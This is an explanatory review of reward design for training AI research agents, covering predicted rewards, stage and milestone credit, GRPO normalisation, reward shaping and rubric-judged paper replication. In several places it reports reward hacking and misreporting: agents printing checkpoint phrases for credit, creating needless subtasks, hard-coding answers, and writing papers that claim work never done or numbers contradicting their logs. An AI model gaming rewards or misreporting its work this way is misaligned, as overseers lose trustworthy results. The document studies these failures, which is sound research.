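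Finding out requires running some of the rejected ideas anyway. At the higher threshold, running a random tenth of them would use 100 of the 1,000 GPU-hours saved. Thirty results give only a rough estimate, but the estimate improves as more batches go through the gate.

### Training on predicted rewards

*DSWorld* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) replaces only the slow steps of an episode with predictions. A small network, the router, classifies each action by whether it needs heavy computation. The system runs quick actions, such as inspecting a table, and a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model predicts the output of slow ones.

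The second method, WMRL (world model reinforcement learning; Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026), replaces most real executions with predictions. The predictor is the same language model that the agent starts from, with no extra training. It is prompted to check for problems such as missing imports, wrong column names and excessive run time, and to judge the quality of the solution.

Both teams tested their trained agents with real execution. The DSWorld scores come from 21 MLE-bench tasks and the WMRL scores from 14 Kaggle tasks that the agents had not trained on, so only scores within a column are comparable.

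| Reward during training | DSWorld, 8B agent | WMRL, 4B agent | WMRL, 9B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.8 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Real results | 18.1 | 15.2 | 18.8 |
| Predictions from a prompted model | 10.9 | 12.9 | 16.1 |
| Predictions from a fine-tuned model | 17.7 | – | – |
| Predictions corrected with some real results | – | 16.4 | 21.6 |

The DSWorld agent trained with a fine-tuned predictor came close to the agent trained on real results, in about a fourteenth of the training time. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was the predictor, the agent ended up worse than before training. The fine-tuned predictor was right about whether code would run 95% of the time, compared with 63% for DeepSeek, but it was no better at judging quality. On a sample of the pairs from Zheng and colleagues, it picked the better program 51.8% of the time and DeepSeek 53.9%. The agent therefore probably learned mainly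 to write programs that run. That is useful for a small model whose code often fails, but training with such a predictor would do little for an agent whose code nearly always runs.

The analysis behind WMRL splits a predicted score into three parts:

$$\hat r = r + b + \xi$$

where $r$ is the real score, $b$ a systematic bias and $\xi$ random noise. Noise makes the updates less steady, but smaller steps reduce its effect. Bias points the updates in the wrong direction, and the WMRL team prove a bound on the final shortfall that includes a term proportional to the square of the largest bias. More training does not shrink that term.

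To reduce the bias, the trainer also actually runs about a tenth of the groups. It fits a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones and applies it to all the other predictions. When the predictions are unreliable, it also gives the groups with real scores up to four times as much weight. For the smaller agent, this raised training time from 269 GPU-hours with predictions alone to 286, compared with 883 with real results. Mixing real and predicted rewards without these corrections gave a score of 13.5, so the real runs alone do not explain the improvement to 16.4. At both sizes, the agents trained with the corrections also beat the ones trained entirely on real results. This may be more than luck, but there is no obvious reason why a method designed to imitate real scores would improve on them.

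Neither WMRL nor DSWorld reports retraining its predictor while the agent learned. The WMRL trainer refits only the conversion curve. It first fits the curve after 200 pairs of predicted and real scores, then refits it after every 64 new pairs. With one real group of eight episodes per update, the first fit comes after 25 updates and later ones come every eight updates. DSWorld fine-tuned its predictor beforehand and trained the agent for only ten updates. That gives a policy little time to find the predictor's weaknesses, so the result is weak evidence about a run of several hundred updates.

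### The bias against unusual ideas

A predictor's training data contains many examples of common techniques and few or none of a new one. A well-calibrated predictor will predict something close to the average for an idea it has little information about, which puts good unusual ideas at a disadvantage. Suppose predictions and real gains are jointly normal with correlation $r$, and the predictor is perfectly calibrated. An idea with a real gain of $y$ then receives an average prediction of $r^2 y$. If $r$ is 0.8 for familiar ideas and 0.4 for unusual ones, and one idea of each kind has a real gain of two standard deviations, the familiar idea gets an average prediction of 1.28 and the unusual one 0.32. In a group of these two, GRPO would give the unusual idea a negative advantage even though the two gains are equal.

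The disadvantage can grow over time because a gate that rejects unusual ideas also prevents the runs that would show it was wrong. A policy trained on the predictions also proposes fewer unusual ideas.

The effect of a familiar change can be hard to predict in an unusual setting. In the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, one idea for identifying dog breeds was to regularise a simple classifier ten times more strongly, restricting how closely it could fit the data. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would drop by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. The usual expectation may have failed because the classifier in this program only supplied the starting weights for a neural network that then trained further.

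The conversion curve in WMRL can't repair this bias because it never falls as the predicted score rises, so it can't move an underrated idea above an overrated one. The proof that the corrections remove the bias also assumes the bias depends only on the real score. That assumption fails if two equally good ideas get different predictions because one is more familiar. The policy can learn that the unusual idea was better only from the groups with real scores.

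Ko and colleagues counter the bias with a bonus for uncertainty. Their agent selects the program with the highest value of

$$v + \beta\,(1 - p_{\max})$$

where $v$ is the predicted improvement, $p_{\max}$ the predictor's confidence and $\beta$ the size of the bonus. In an eight-hour test, adding the bonus when improving working programs raised the average percentile from 38.6 to 45.4. But the confidence measures how sure the model is about the type of error, if any. An unusual program that clearly runs gets almost no bonus, however uncertain its score.

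A developer can protect unusual ideas more directly by reserving some real experiments for the proposals least like anything in the predictor's training data and retraining the predictor on the results.

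## Giving partial credit for how far a program gets

A policy that mostly writes broken programs may get no learning signal. Yang and colleagues (2025) included tasks in their Kaggle experiments on which the untrained model wrote as few as one valid program in 128 attempts. At that rate, 97% of groups of four and 94% of groups of eight contain no valid program, so GRPO learns nothing from them if every failure earns the same reward.

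Agents in other fields have the same problem. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains tool-using agents and gives a failed episode a reward of up to 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent carried out. On 38% of the training tasks, every attempt would have earned the same reward without this partial credit.

### Print statements as checkpoints

Yang and colleagues measure how far a program gets before it crashes. Before each run, a second copy of the original model, whose weights stay frozen, inserts print statements into the agent's script. The prompt lists seven:

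1. imported packages
2. loaded data
3. defined model
4. training loss
5. trained model
6. testing loss
7. predicted test labels

Each statement must come after the operation it reports, and the copy may not change anything else. The trainer then searches the terminal output for these phrases. A failed program earns −10 plus 0.1 for each phrase found, so one that crashes while training its model gets about −9.7. A valid submission earns its real score, with the sign reversed if lower scores are better.

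The credit depends slightly on the method as well as on progress, because the two loss statements apply only to programs that compute those losses. A random forest that computes neither loss and crashes while saving its predictions gets −9.5, while a neural network that computes both and crashes at the same point gets −9.3.

The model being trained must not insert the statements itself, because it could then earn credit by printing "trained model" without training anything. Having a frozen copy insert them mostly solves this problem, but perhaps not completely. The trainer searches the whole output, so a matching phrase printed by the agent's own code would presumably count. The agent could learn the phrases, since half of its prompts ask it to improve an earlier program and can include that program's output. A developer could prevent this by adding a random string to the inserted statements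 after the agent has written its script.

In an ablation on three tasks, average scores rose faster and levelled off sooner with the inserted statements. Without them, training runs more often failed to produce any valid program. The averages leave out the partial credit but count every invalid program as −10, so they mostly reflect how many programs ran. One more working program in a hundred raises the average about as much as adding 0.1 to every valid score.

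Sparse rewards can also lead an agent to avoid machine learning. In one task, the agent had to pick out the words in a tweet that express its sentiment. The score was Jaccard similarity, which measures how much two sets of words overlap. The agent wrote the similarity function into its program and searched each test tweet for the best phrase, without training a model. Yang and colleagues explain that loading the training data is hard for a small model, so the agent settled on a solution that didn't need the data. Partial credit makes it easier to learn to load data, but it doesn't penalise this shortcut, because a valid submission earns its real score however few stages the program went through.

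### Milestones up to a gold medal

Zhou and colleagues, who trained agents on tiny artificial tasks, extend partial credit to the quality of the result. Their reward is

$$r = 0.1\,f + 0.3\,I_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\,I_{\text{median}} + 0.2\,I_{\text{bronze}} + 0.2\,I_{\text{silver}} + 0.1\,I_{\text{gold}}$$

where $f$ is the share of turns in which the agent put its reasoning inside the required tags. Each $I$ is 1 if the submission reaches that milestone and 0 otherwise. The milestones add up, so a silver medal also earns the credit for bronze, the median and a valid file.

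| Result, with all tags correct | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid submission | 0.1 |
| Valid but worthless submission | 0.4 |
| Better than the median threshold | 0.5 |
| Bronze | 0.7 |
| Silver | 0.9 |
| Gold | 1.0 |

Quality can add up to 0.6 to the reward, twice as much as validity. But an improvement raises the reward only if it crosses a threshold. On the road-damage task, where silver requires a macro-F1 of 0.55 and gold requires 0.68, scores of 0.56 and 0.67 both earn 0.9, while 0.54 earns at most 0.7.

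To test the effect of the milestones, Zhou and colleagues trained the same models with a sparse reward of $0.1f + 0.9\,I_{\text{gold}}$. The table gives results on the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite in the ReAct framework.

| Model | Medals: untrained | Gold-only reward | Milestone reward | Valid submissions: untrained | Gold-only reward | Milestone reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 13 | 14 |
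| 14B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| 30B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 19 | 22 |

At every size, models trained with the milestone reward won medals on only one to three more tasks than those trained with the sparse reward. Zhou and colleagues write that the sparse-reward models regressed, but these models won exactly as many medals as the untrained ones. Rewarding only gold medals seems to have taught them little about modelling.

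The gold-only reward is also a weak baseline. A developer would more likely consider using the measured score, with 0 for a crash, and the study doesn't compare milestones with that reward. It also doesn't test each milestone separately, so the credit for a valid file may account for much of the benefit.

### When validity swamps quality

The reward of −10 for failure almost hides differences in quality between working programs whenever other programs in the batch fail. Suppose four programs earn −9.9, −9.5, 0.64 and 0.66. Their standard deviation is 5.2, so GRPO would give the two working programs advantages that differ by only 0.004. If both failures earned 0, the difference would be 0.06, about sixteen times as large. Yang and colleagues used PPO, an algorithm that trains a second model to supply the baseline, but the gap in reward between failing and working programs is still far larger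 than the gap between working ones.

The problem persists even when most programs work. If one program in twenty fails, failures alone give the rewards a standard deviation of about 2.3, more than a hundred times the difference between scores of 0.64 and 0.66. The same pressure may have pushed the agent toward logistic regression on the pizza task.

Yang and colleagues also tried rescaling rewards to a range such as 0 to 1 and saw no significant difference. This is expected if they rescaled all the rewards together, including the −10, because the relative gaps between rewards would not change. To make quality matter more, a developer has to shrink the gap between the worst valid score and failure.

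With some metrics, a reward of −10 for crashing isn't low enough. One of the 12 tasks, predicting which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer, is scored by log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions and has no upper limit. When the untrained model worked on this task in AIDE, its loss was 11.48. As a reward, that would be −11.48, so a valid submission would earn less than a program that crashed on its first line. *Frontis-MA1* puts bounds on the score, which prevents this.

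### When tiny differences become large updates

When every program in a group fails, GRPO causes the opposite problem by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. This removes the original scale of the rewards, so a difference of 0.1 between two failures can have as much effect as the difference between failure and success in another group. In the table, every failed program imports its packages, and one in the first group also loads the data.

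| Rewards in the group | Advantage of the best program with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| −9.9, −9.9, −9.9, −9.8 | +1.73 | +0.08 |
| −9.9, −9.9, −9.9, 0.65 | +1.73 | +7.91 |
| 0.64, 0.64, 0.64, 0.66 | +1.73 | +0.02 |

When advantages are divided by the standard deviation, loading the data in a program that later crashes can earn the same advantage as writing the only program that works. This may be useful at the start, when loading the data is the next thing to learn, but it is harmful when the difference in reward means little. Suppose none of four episodes in the gold-only experiment wins a gold medal, and one omits the reasoning tags in two of its twenty turns. Its reward is 0.09 and the others get 0.10, so its advantage is −1.73, about the same as for the crashed episode in the road-damage example. Some of the poor results with the gold-only reward may come from updates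 like this, which train the agent to include the tags.

Without the division, the updates preserve the relative sizes of the rewards, so a reward of −10 again makes differences in quality negligible. A developer who drops the division therefore also needs to choose a sensible scale for the rewards.

The robotics study by Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, combines the two. Its reward is

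$$R = \text{success} + \lambda q$$

where success is 0 or 1, $q$ is a quality score from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. Failures earn between 0 and 0.2 and successes between 1 and 1.2, so every success ranks above every failure. In a group of failures, ordinary GRPO would cancel $\lambda$:

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda q_i - \lambda\,\text{mean}(q)}{\lambda\,\text{std}(q)} = \frac{q_i - \text{mean}(q)}{\text{std}(q)}$$

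A weight of 0.001 would then have the same effect as 0.2. Deng and colleagues instead subtract the mean reward of the other episodes in the group and don't divide, which keeps the updates from failed groups small.

On four simulated tasks, their method reached the same success rates as a pass-or-fail reward with up to 56% fewer episodes. Their quality score measures how gently the robot moves, for example by the largest force it applies to objects it shouldn't touch, so the result does not directly show that credit for progress would help as much. They also assume that improving quality doesn't make success less likely. For programs, that assumption is plausible for loading data but much less so for reasoning tags.

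Dropping the division also reduces the influence of hard tasks, and Bay and Yearick show by how much for pass-or-fail rewards. In large groups, the division gives a small improvement in the pass rate $p$ a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The weight is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 10 at 1%. Without division it is the same at every pass rate.

### Credit that leaves the best policy unchanged

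Even on a sensible scale, partial credit can change which behaviour earns the most. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an early experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The developer assigns each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which can express how promising the situation is. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

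$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem states that a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. The cyclist would lose on the way back whatever it had gained on the way out.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds a condition for tasks that end. When one adds up the extra rewards over an episode of $N$ steps, the potentials in the middle cancel:

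$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Here $U$ is the original total and $U_\Phi$ the total with the extra reward. The agent's choices affect the final potential but not the starting one. In his example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the worse ending earns 1,000 and the better one 110. The final potential therefore has to be zero, so the agent loses its credit when the episode ends.

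Suppose a research agent has a potential of 0.2 once it has loaded the data and 0.4 once it has trained a model.

| Step | Program that crashes | Program that scores 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Loads the data | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Trains a model | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Episode ends | −0.4 | 0.68 − 0.4 = +0.28 |
| Total | 0 | 0.68 |

The totals are the same as without partial credit. Plain GRPO uses only the total, so this kind of credit would have no effect on it, and a group of four crashes would still give it no training signal. It can get a signal from such a group only if some failures have a higher total than others, which the theorem does not allow.

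Potentials can help a trainer that scores steps separately. *PGPO* (2026), for example, estimates potentials from the episodes in a group and turns the change in potential at each step into an advantage. In the table, such a trainer could reinforce loading the data and discourage the step that crashed. Klassen notes that the ideal potential for a situation is the reward the best policy would still earn from there, which the developer can only estimate.

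### How the two schemes fare

Neither scheme meets the theorem's condition, because in both the agent keeps its credit at the end.

The distortion in the scheme of Yang and colleagues is small, since only failures receive stage credit and it never exceeds 0.7, but it can still reverse a choice between unreliable programs. Suppose two programs each fail 10% of the time. The first scores 0.66 when it works and crashes before the first checkpoint when it fails. The second scores 0.60 when it works and crashes after the last checkpoint when it fails. Without stage credit, the first program has the higher expected reward, −0.41 against −0.46. With stage credit, the second program's expected reward rises to −0.39, above the first's. If the program with the highest score never fails, stage credit can't change the best choice as long as valid scores stay above −9.3, the most a failed run can receive.

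The milestone reward changes the objective much more. A program that always wins silver earns 0.9, and one that either wins gold or crashes must win gold 89% of the time to match that on average. A valid but worthless file earns 0.4, which is more than the gold-or-crash program averages if it wins less than a third of the time. This suits a developer who wants dependable results, but it discourages the risky ideas that may produce the best ones.

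Giving the reward for a milestone only once at least limits how much the agent can collect. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trained agents that can hand subtasks to copies of themselves. When the agents earned a bonus for each successful subtask, they created many easy, unnecessary ones, and success on the main task fell sharply after 40 updates. A bonus based on the *share* of successful subtasks avoided this.

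Some developers leave partial credit out of training. In *VH-GPO* (2026), an agent shops online for a product that matches a request. The benchmark gives a partial score when a product meets some of the requirements, but the trainer rewards only a perfect match. This removes the distortion caused by partial credit, but the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all near misses.

A developer could also give partial credit only at the start of training and remove it once most groups contain a working program, so that the rest of training optimises the real score. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested such a schedule. One risk is that by the time partial credit is removed, the agent might mostly write safe, simple programs and be slow to change.

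## Grading replications with weighted rubrics

Giving credit for stages or medals requires a task that ends in a single score, and many research tasks do not. To replicate a paper, for example, an agent must implement a method, compare it with other methods, perhaps on several datasets, and find the pattern that the paper reports. A developer can grade such work with a *rubric*, a list or tree of weighted requirements, and use a language model as a *judge* to decide which requirements the agent has met.

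The best-known rubrics of this kind come from OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025), which covers 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference. OpenAI wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications, but not the rubric, and it may not look at the original code. It must write all the code itself, including a script that reproduces the results from start to finish. When the agent stops, the benchmark copies its files to a clean machine and runs the script there, to separate results that the code produces from numbers that the agent typed in.

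### From leaves to a score

The root of each tree is the whole replication, and its branches are the paper's main contributions. The authors split these until each leaf was a single requirement that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves of three types:

- *Code development* (3,674 leaves): the source code appears to implement something correctly.
- *Execution* (4,076 leaves): the script actually ran a particular experiment.
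- *Result match* (566 leaves): the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

The judge marks each leaf 0 or 1. The score of any other node $v$ is the weighted average of its children's scores:

$$S_v = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c\,S_c}{\sum_{c} w_c}$$

A node's weight only sets its importance relative to its siblings. A leaf's weight in the final score is the product of the shares along its path to the root.

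A hypothetical paper claims that a new loss function makes a classifier more accurate. Its rubric tree has two equally weighted branches, the method and the experiment. In the method branch, the loss function has weight 2 and the training loop weight 1. In the experiment branch, the test script and the completed runs have weight 1 each, and the result has weight 2. Three agents attempt the replication. A writes all the code but never runs it, B runs everything but gets a different result, and C confirms the paper's finding but uses its own loss function instead of the paper's.

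| Requirement | Type | Share of score | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New loss function | Code | 33.3% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Training loop | Code | 16.7% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test script | Code | 12.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both classifiers trained and tested | Execution | 12.5% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New loss gives higher accuracy | Result | 25.0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | | 62.5% | 75.0% | 66.7% |

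Agent A gets full marks for the method and a quarter of the marks for the experiment, for an average of 62.5%. It ran nothing, but it scored only about four points lower than the one agent that confirmed the finding.

### The judge's accuracy and its price

To test judges, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared their marks with the judges'. They measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of deserving leaves that it passes. Random marking scores 0.49. The judge they chose, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.83 and cost about \$66 per attempt. The larger o1 scored 0.84 and cost \$830 per attempt.

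The judge was most accurate on result leaves (F1 of 0.94) and least accurate on code leaves (0.72), as expected, since comparing a number with a table is easier than finding a bug by reading. The judge also grades code leaves without the run's log, so it can pass a function even when the log records that it crashed.

At \$66 per attempt, grading would dominate many training budgets. Faraday, the replication agent from an earlier section, trained on about 52,700 episodes, which would have cost \$3.5 million to grade at that price. Models have become much cheaper since 2025, but a tree with hundreds of leaves still needs hundreds of judgments. In a preliminary test on one attempt, having the judge score whole subtrees instead of leaves cut the cost tenfold with only a slight loss of accuracy, but the team also saw cases where it worked badly.

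A lighter version, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips the run and grades only the code leaves. It needs no GPU, and grading costs about \$10. The team also expects the agent to need half as long, which would cut the cost of an o1 attempt, including grading, from about \$466 to \$210. But o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. By the earlier formula for choosing with a proxy, a proxy that costs 45% as much as the full version needs a correlation of about 0.8 to be worth using alone. The correlation among attempts at a single paper, which matters for GRPO, may also differ from 0.48.

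### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The agent scores in the original study are now out of date. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, o1 scored 26.6%, while the best of three attempts by people who had or were studying for machine learning doctorates scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an overview from September, found no later results. In October *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can control their own run time, reported 40.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 35.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 31.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These averages cover only four, seven and nine runs, so the order of the three models is uncertain. The study stopped each script after four hours on an H100, whereas the benchmark's instructions allow seven days on a slower GPU, so some experiments may have lost marks only because they didn't finish. Astra's score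 can't be compared with the similar human score, which comes from three papers and the best of three attempts.

### What the tree pays for

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 35.4% of the available marks for code, 1.8% for execution and 0.7% for results. Its overall score of 21.0% implies that the rubric's code items carry a little under 60% of the weight, and that at least 20 of Claude's 21 points came from code. The same calculation for o1 puts the weight of code at a little over 50%. An agent could therefore earn about half of all marks with correct code that it never ran. The agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, which is very short for a conference paper's experiments.

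Starace and colleagues include the code leaves so that scores rise gradually as agents improve. A tree with only result leaves would measure replication more purely, but almost every agent would have scored zero on it, and even the best human attempts earned only 8.9% of the marks for results. Including code leaves is a sensible compromise for a benchmark. But when the score is used as a reward, it has the same drawback as credit for a valid but worthless submission, because the policy can raise its average by writing more code and skipping the slow, uncertain work of reproducing results.

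The weights add to this pressure because they reflect how important a requirement is relative to its siblings, not necessarily how hard it is. In the invented tree, writing the training loop carries more weight than training and testing both classifiers, although the loop might take ten minutes to write and the runs might take all night. An agent with a time limit scores highest if it starts with the requirements that earn the most weight per hour.

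Experts may also misjudge how important each criterion is. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined expert-written rubrics for office and terminal tasks. They had GPT-5.5 play five expert personas, who voted on which criteria were essential, and compared the votes with the weights. In 10 of 48 rubrics, criteria with fewer votes tended to have higher weights. The human experts, rather than GPT-5.5, may be right in some of these cases.

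Their measure of *failure score retention* is useful whoever decides what is essential. It is the largest share of the score that an attempt can keep after failing exactly one core requirement. With positive weights, this is

$$1 - \min_{i \in \text{core}} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the score that requirement $i$ carries. If the runs and the result are the core of the invented tree, an agent can fail a core requirement and keep 87.5%. A developer can calculate this before training and raise the weights of core requirements that are too cheap to skip.

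A fixed list also penalises valid alternatives. In PaperBench, one leaf requires the agent to sort a reward signal into 32 bins by a particular rounding rule. An agent that encodes the signal differently loses the mark even if its model works just as well. This is defensible when the aim is to copy a method exactly, but it works against training an agent to solve research problems. In the invented tree, Agent C scores lower than Agent B, although C confirmed the finding and B did not. PaperBench acknowledges that many other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid. Its trees also don't record dependencies between requirements, so an agent can earn marks for a result that depends on code the judge has failed.

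### Requiring every condition

Graders can stop easy marks from compensating for a missing result by counting only complete successes. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 93 replication tasks from 12 research areas. The best agent had a partial score of 59% but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks. Validation was the agents' weakest stage. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics papers, reports both a weighted score and the share of runs that score above 0.9 on every dimension.

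*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the strict rule to new research. Scientists connected with US national laboratories proposed 15 follow-ups to published or forthcoming papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. A separate integrity rubric covers problems such as results that can't be traced to a log. Nine agents wrote 135 follow-up papers, and none met every condition. Of these, 114 failed the integrity rubric, most often because the paper claimed work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its records.

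This rule is sound for a benchmark but useless as a reward for these agents, since 135 zeros would give GRPO no training signal. A developer could instead use integrity as a gate, so that a paper with invented results earns 0 and an honest one earns partial credit on the other criteria. Twenty-one papers would have passed such a gate, 11 of them by GPT-6 Astra. However, strict gates magnify the judge's errors. If an integrity rubric had 20 items and the judge wrongly failed 2% of them at random, about a third of honest papers would earn nothing.

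### Replica and Faraday

Falck and colleagues used rubric scores to train an agent, whereas PaperBench uses them to measure agents. They could not rely on expert-written rubric trees, because each takes tens of hours to write. Instead, they largely automated the creation of their task collection, *Replica*. A vision-language model finds a results figure in a paper, blacks it out and turns it into a task, and the team then removes faulty tasks by hand. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers published between 1990 and 2026. Another 68 tasks, from papers that apply AI to the sciences, are for testing. In the final version, the agent has 60 minutes and a seventh of an H200 GPU for each task.

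Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task. It doesn't see the original figure, because otherwise the rubric might dwell on axis ranges and exact values instead of the paper's claim. The agent never sees the rubric. Each rubric has five dimensions:

1. how closely the new figure resembles the original
2. how well the replication supports the paper's claim
3. whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes
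4. whether the agent used its compute well
5. whether it acted with integrity

Replica's judge is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.5. It gets the original figure, the agent's files and the full trajectory, and it can run the agent's code. PaperBench's judge can only read the submission, and if the submission is long, it reads at most ten files. Replica's judge gives each dimension a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the plain average of the five scores. Integrity therefore counts for only a fifth of the reward, so an agent that faked its figure could in principle still score 0.8, although a competent judge would presumably mark down the other dimensions too.

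The policy, Faraday, is a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen that passes most of its programming to Codex. After training, the team ran it eight times on every task alongside Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each in its own coding program. Faraday had a higher average score than both on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the held-out ones. If the three agents were equally good, each would lead on about a third of the tasks, so the held-out result is very unlikely to be luck. Faraday's average improvement on held-out tasks was modest, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5.

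### Why the team averaged three judgments

A judge that grades the same episode twice may give two different scores. GRPO compares episodes in a group, so what matters is how large this noise is relative to the real differences within the group. If the true scores in a group have variance $\sigma_s^2$, a single judgment adds noise with variance $\sigma_j^2$, and the trainer averages $m$ judgments, then

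$$\text{noise share} = \frac{\sigma_j^2/m}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_j^2/m}$$

This part of the within-group variance comes from the judge. A trainer that ignores it will reinforce some episodes only because the judge happened to score them too high. The problem grows as the policy improves and its episodes become more alike, because $\sigma_s^2$ shrinks while the judge's noise does not.

Falck and colleagues measured the noise share on 16 groups of eight episodes, scoring every episode eight times. They compared their rubric judge with a plain judge, which was the same model given a single general prompt for all tasks. The plain judge needed eight judgments to reach the noise share that the rubric judge reached with three. Relative to the real differences, a single plain judgment is therefore 8/3 (about 2.7) times as noisy. In the table, the 30% noise share for one rubric judgment is an invented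 figure, and the other values are calculated from it using that ratio.

| Judgments averaged | Rubric judge | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 53% |
| 3 | 13% | 28% |
| 8 | 5% | 13% |

The first few repeat judgments bring most of the benefit, but each one adds to the cost. Faraday's trainer began averaging three judgments only late in the run, so about three-quarters of the updates relied on a single noisy score.

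Averaging a judge's scores does not remove errors that the judge makes every time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into true reward, bias and noise, much as the WMRL team did with predicted scores. The repeated errors are the bias, which may be a preference for long answers or for answers that contain self-praise. A judge that only counted words would have no noise, but its scores would still be a very poor reward.

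### Do people agree with the judge?

The judge that supplied Faraday's rewards also scored the comparison with Claude and GPT-5.5. A lead under that judge could mean that Faraday produces better replications or that it has learned what GPT-5.5 scores highly. The held-out tasks have new rubrics but the same rubric writer, five dimensions and judge, so results on them can't distinguish between these explanations.

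Some evidence suggests that Faraday did more than adapt to the judge. A model with access to the judge's feedback rewrote the GPT-5.5 agent's prompt over 24 rounds, but the scores barely rose, so instructions alone did not reproduce what Faraday learned. A preference of GPT-5.5 for its own code can't explain the result either, because Faraday's lead over the GPT-5.5 agent was larger than its lead over Claude.

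The scores by dimension are less favourable to Faraday. On the training tasks, it led on depth of experiments, support for the claim and resemblance to the original figure, but only matched Claude on faithful implementation and integrity. Yet the team describes Faraday as the more rigorous scientist, saying it builds the mechanism under test where other agents hard-code the answer. In one task, the coding tool proposed setting a network's weights by hand after training failed, and Faraday stopped it and found a training recipe that worked. Such cases come from the tasks with the largest margins in Faraday's favour, so they are weak evidence of its typical behaviour.

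To compare the judge with people, 19 researchers produced 76 blind rankings of six episodes each, across ten tasks. The table gives the average Kendall correlations between rankings and, calculated from them, the share of pairs of episodes that two rankings put in the same order.

| Comparison | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with people | 0.19 | 60% |
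| Plain judge with people | 0.15 | 58% |
| One person with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge with itself | 0.66 | 83% |

The two judges disagreed strongly on all ten tasks. This makes the comparison more sensitive, but the judges' agreement with people is probably higher on ordinary tasks. Even on these tasks, the rubric judge's advantage is slight. When the two judges ordered a pair of episodes differently, people agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, and a difference that large would arise by chance in about one study in nine ($p = 0.109$).

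The low agreement among people doesn't fully excuse the judge. Suppose each person's ranking reflects a shared view plus independent, normally distributed noise. A judge that followed the shared view exactly would then have an expected correlation with one person of

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi \times 0.30}{2}\right)} \approx 0.47$$

The rubric judge's 0.19 is well below that. The judge is much more consistent than people are, but it evidently rewards some things they don't value.

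In a second study, 11 researchers ranked sets of three episodes, one each from Faraday, Claude and GPT-5.5, and placed Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings. Falck and colleagues had picked only sets in which the judge scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both rivals. The result therefore means that people usually agree with the judge when it scores Faraday much higher. As the team points out, it doesn't show that people prefer Faraday on average. Any agent would look good on episodes chosen this way, so a useful control would be to select sets in which the judge strongly favoured Claude. Blind rankings on a random sample of held-out tasks would show directly whether people prefer Faraday on average.

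### How policies exploit rubrics

Studies of written answers show how a policy can exploit a rubric reward over a long training run. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the others. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the grades. At each checkpoint, the team counted the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied but all three checkers rejected.

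| Judge during training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the model had stopped improving. On a separate medical benchmark, the model peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The judges erred by passing a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, crediting claims that the answer only implied, or accepting a related topic in place of the exact point.

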